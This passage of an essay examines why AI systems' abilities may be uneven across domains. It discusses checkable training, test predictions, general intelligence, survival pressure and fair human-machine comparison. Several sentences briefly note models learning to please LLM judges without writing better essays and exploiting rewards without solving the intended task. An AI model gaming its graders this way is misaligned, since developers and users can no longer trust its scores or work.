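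"Caring" can also explain any result, because we can say that a developer cared about whatever its model does well and didn't care about whatever it does badly. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how much the developer cared before looking at the scores, for instance by counting training environments, but developers seldom publish such figures.

Programming provides a better comparison, because some qualities of a program are easier to check than others. Karpathy complained that agents write code that works but is bloated, repetitive and fragile. He also couldn't get models to simplify microGPT, his attempt at the shortest possible program for training a language model. Tests reward code that runs, and he suspects that training includes little or no reward for elegance. He sees no fundamental obstacle to adding one. He also thinks almost anything can be made checkable to some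 extent, for example by having a panel of LLMs judge an essay. If so, strong performance should spread to other tasks as developers add more kinds of checking, though a model could learn to score well with the judges without writing better essays.

### What a laboratory adds

Training data can make a model better at one task than another even when both are equally easy to check. In 2025, when Karpathy was building nanochat, a small and unusually designed system for training chatbots, he found that coding agents were good at routine code, which has many examples on the internet. But when they worked on nanochat itself, they kept treating his unusual design as a standard one. Both kinds of code can be checked by running them, so ease of checking alone doesn't explain the difference. Karpathy reported that coding agents improved greatly from December of that year.

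His examples are one expert's impressions of systems whose training he could not inspect. Bhatia's model of the 15 puzzle is stronger evidence that data can cause strange gaps, though it can't show that data cause most of the gaps in commercial models.

### Predictions that could fail

If the mechanism argument is right, gains between one model and its successor should be larger in domains that received more checkable training. Let gᵢ be the gain in domain i, in human standard deviations, and let vᵢ be a rating of that training which somebody made before seeing any scores. Researchers could then fit

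gᵢ = a + b × vᵢ

across many domains. The part a is the gain that all domains share, while b shows how much extra gain comes with extra training. The mechanism argument predicts that b will be clearly above zero. If b is close to zero and a is large, the claim that abilities rise together looks better. The researchers would also need to account for how much room for improvement each domain had left, since a model can't gain much on a test it has nearly mastered.

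Researchers could run a similar test within a single domain, programming. As models improve, the share of their programs that pass tests should rise faster than experts' ratings of the programs' quality, unless developers have begun to reward quality. The experts should not know which model wrote which program.

An experiment would be more convincing. A laboratory could train two copies of a model and include a large amount of chess in the training of only one. If the argument is right, that copy's chess will improve much more than, say, its cooking advice. Equal improvement in both would be strong evidence against the argument.

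It also predicts that companies with different training priorities will produce models with different profiles. The results so far are ambiguous. Prunty and colleagues found similar profiles in six models from Google and OpenAI, while Epoch AI found a slight pattern peculiar to Claude. Similar profiles could mean that one capacity dominates, or that the companies train on much the same things. Testing a model from a company with very different priorities would help distinguish these explanations.

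### The case for one general capacity

Understanding electrons didn't help our ancestors leave more children, so natural selection can't have built a special faculty for physics. Yet people do physics with brains that evolved for foraging. They also invented chess, as Hassabis pointed out to LeCun. One explanation is that people have a general capacity to form new concepts and reason with them in any domain.

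Defenders of the idea of general intelligence argue that without it, animals would differ more in what they can do. An octopus might regularly get food through a series of actions that no person could understand, because it had a kind of thinking that we lack. In fact, although some animals outdo us in their own niches, we can usually work out what they are doing and why. Without general intelligence, people would also generalise worse, and whole fields of nature would make no sense to them however long they studied.

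A machine with such a capacity could notice that it was bad at something, study it and improve. Its weaknesses would be temporary, however strange they looked at first. The strong general factor across AI models fits this view, and so does how quickly some weaknesses have disappeared.

The defenders' argument that we have never met anything people can't understand is less convincing than it sounds, because people might fail to recognise such a thing or dismiss it as noise. The octopus is a fairer test, because we would at least see it succeed.

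Understanding an ability is also different from having it. Biologists can explain how a nutcracker finds its seeds, but they could not find 2,500 caches from memory. And to do physics, a foraging brain needs years of schooling, written records, instruments and the work of many other people. Without such support, skills can transfer poorly, as they did for the market children who failed at school sums.

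A critic can also accept that a general capacity exists but argue that it comes in degrees, since some animals seem smarter than others across many tasks, and so do some language models. A system might then have enough of the capacity to close some gaps but not others.

So the case for a general capacity is good evidence that a mind can learn things its past never prepared it for, but it doesn't imply that the mind will be equally good at everything at any given time. Learning also requires retaining what one has learned. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories, so it could not use whatever general capacity it had to remove a weakness permanently without help from its developers.

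### Survival as a levelling pressure

The other objection to the analogy implies that machines will be more uneven than animals. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy argues that animals face many kinds of task in a dangerous world where "failing at any task means death". Miscounting letters has no such consequence for a model, so he expects models to be much more jagged than animals.

Selection for survival can favour repairing the worst weakness in a way that a sum of rewards does not. Suppose an animal faces three independent dangers, with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 of surviving them. Its chance of surviving all three is 0.405. Raising the weakest chance by 0.1 increases this to 0.486, while raising one of the others by 0.1 increases it only to 0.45. Suppose instead that a model has the same chances of success at three kinds of task, but gets a separate, equal reward for each. An improvement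 of 0.1 then adds the same amount to the expected total wherever it occurs, so the sum favours improving the weakest task only if that task is the easiest to improve.

Karpathy's "any task" is too strong, though. Nutcrackers can survive despite forgetting many of their caches, scrub jays can survive with poorer spatial memory, and people can survive while being terrible at long division. Natural selection removes weaknesses that would be fatal in a particular way of life, so it can leave other weaknesses in place and even favour a specialised ability.

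Training can also resemble survival. If a developer rewards an agent only for completing a long project that needs planning, programming and memory, the chance of a reward is again roughly a product, here of the agent's chances of succeeding at each. The agent gains most by improving the weakest of the three. More training on long tasks may therefore even out the abilities those tasks require, while abilities that never affect the result stay as they were.

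Maconochie makes a related argument about single lifetimes. Adults bear the consequences of their mistakes, so they either practise what they are bad at or learn to avoid it. A model's mistakes lead its developer to change a later version, but no conversation lastingly changes the model that made them. He recognises that model design and uneven data may be enough to explain jaggedness. He also says a system that carried the consequences of its errors forward and stayed just as jagged would prove him wrong.

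He has no measurements to show that adults are more even than children. Part of the smoothness he sees may come from adults avoiding what they do badly. On ten tests that correlate at 0.3, the average gap between a person's best and worst scores is 2.6 standard deviations. If everyone could skip their three worst tests, the gap would fall to 1.6 without any change in ability. People and models may also differ in this respect, since people often turn down work they can't do, while the models that Wu and colleagues tested often went along with impossible requests.

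If the need to survive does make animals' abilities more even, then animals are uneven in spite of a pressure that machines mostly lack. The base-rate argument would still give us a reason to expect machines to be uneven too, but we couldn't use the amount of unevenness in animals to predict the amount in machines.

### Fair comparisons

Some of the apparent difference may come from how people judge machines. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes a bias he calls "anthropofabulation", scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. He examines four criticisms of deep learning: it needs too much data, slightly altered images fool it, nobody can see how it reaches decisions, and it finds ways to get a reward without solving the intended problem. He replies that people share versions of these faults. For example, a pupil who learns to pass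 an exam without learning the subject does much the same as a machine that exploits its reward.

Critics point out that ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, has 14 million labelled pictures. Buckner answers that human learning also involves more examples than people usually suppose. If each second of looking counted as one example, a child awake for 14 hours a day would get 14 million in about nine months, though few would be labelled. The reply works less well for Go, because AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, at least 2,000 times as many as its opponent Lee Sedol could have played in his life.

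Buckner deliberately leaves out several subjects, including language and whether learned strategies transfer to very different tasks. Both are central to the debate about LLMs, so his article is more useful here for its method than its conclusions. He recommends measuring what people actually do before calling a machine's failure inhuman. Rapidata did this in its car wash survey, and more than a quarter of the people answered incorrectly.

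The psychologist Chaz Firestone made a complementary point in a 2020 paper that distinguished performance, which is what a system does on a particular test, from competence, which is what it knows or is able to do. A child may know the answer but be too shy to give it. Firestone recommended giving people and machines similar limits, or adapting the task to each, before inferring a difference in competence. He and Zhenglong Zhou had earlier shown people images that looked like patterns or noise but that a classifier had labelled as objects. When people had to choose among labels, as the classifier does, they picked its label more often than chance. Mitchell lists a 2026 paper that applies the distinction between performance and competence to abstract reasoning.

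An LLM asked to count letters in "strawberry" doesn't see the ten letters as a person does, because it receives text in chunks that often contain several letters. A fairer test would separate the letters. If the model then counts correctly, the problem was how it receives text. If it still fails, it probably can't count reliably. Without such a follow-up, a defender could blame every failure on performance, and no failure could count against the claim that the model is competent. Correct answers need checking too, because the model may have seen them in training.

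Fair testing would therefore probably remove some of the reported unevenness, but we can't expect it to remove all of it. For somebody deciding whether to rely on a model, performance may matter more anyway, because a wrong answer does the same damage whatever caused it.

### Three expectations

People who expect uneven machines may mean that a machine's scores will differ somewhat between domains, that they will differ more than one person's scores do, or that the machine will stay below human level at something. The first could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

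Machines are nearly certain to be somewhat uneven, since exactly equal scores in every domain would be a remarkable coincidence. They are likely to be more uneven than people if developers keep training them as they do now, with unequal rewards and incomplete transfer between domains. But researchers have not yet compared machines with people across a wide range of domains on a common scale, and better training on long tasks could reduce the difference.

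Lasting weaknesses below human level are harder to predict. For example, a system might have the following z-scores on human norms before and after it improves by three standard deviations on every test.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 8 |
| Programming | 1 | 4 |
| Navigation | 0 | 3 |
| Everyday planning | −2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of the four scores | 2.55 | 2.55 |

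The improved system is above the human average on every test, but its unclipped scores are exactly as uneven as before. A typical person's scores on four tests that correlate at 0.3 would have a standard deviation of about 0.72, so the system is three and a half times as uneven as that person both before and after the improvement.

Whether any weakness remains also depends on how finely we divide the tasks. Suppose a system has a 99 per cent chance of beating the human average on each task, independently of the others. Its chance of beating the average on every task is about 90 per cent with ten broad domains, but about one in 23,000 with 1,000 narrow tasks. Real abilities are correlated, which makes beating every average more likely, but a long enough list would probably still contain a weakness. Some of the human averages would also be very high, and a system that answers 95 per cent of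 questions correctly is still below average if people get 98 per cent.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious. This is more modest than predicting lasting weakness, because people also fail at such tasks, and a system could occasionally make absurd mistakes but still make fewer than we do.

The Algorithmic Bridge illustrates the disagreement with drawings. The writer Tomas Pueyo drew human ability as a circle and AI as an irregular blob that grows until it covers the circle. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, redrew AI as a star whose points get longer while the valleys between them stay inside the circle. The essay says that human-level general AI might be "geometrically impossible" in Fraser's picture, because a star can't become a circle. But it calls that picture incomplete, because Fraser's last drawing shows human ability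 as a star too.

However, a star can cover a circle and still have points of any length, as long as its deepest valley lies outside the circle. Fraser assumes in the drawing that the valleys won't move. But the best score on ARC-AGI-3, one of the essay's examples of a deep valley, has since risen from under 1 per cent to over 60.
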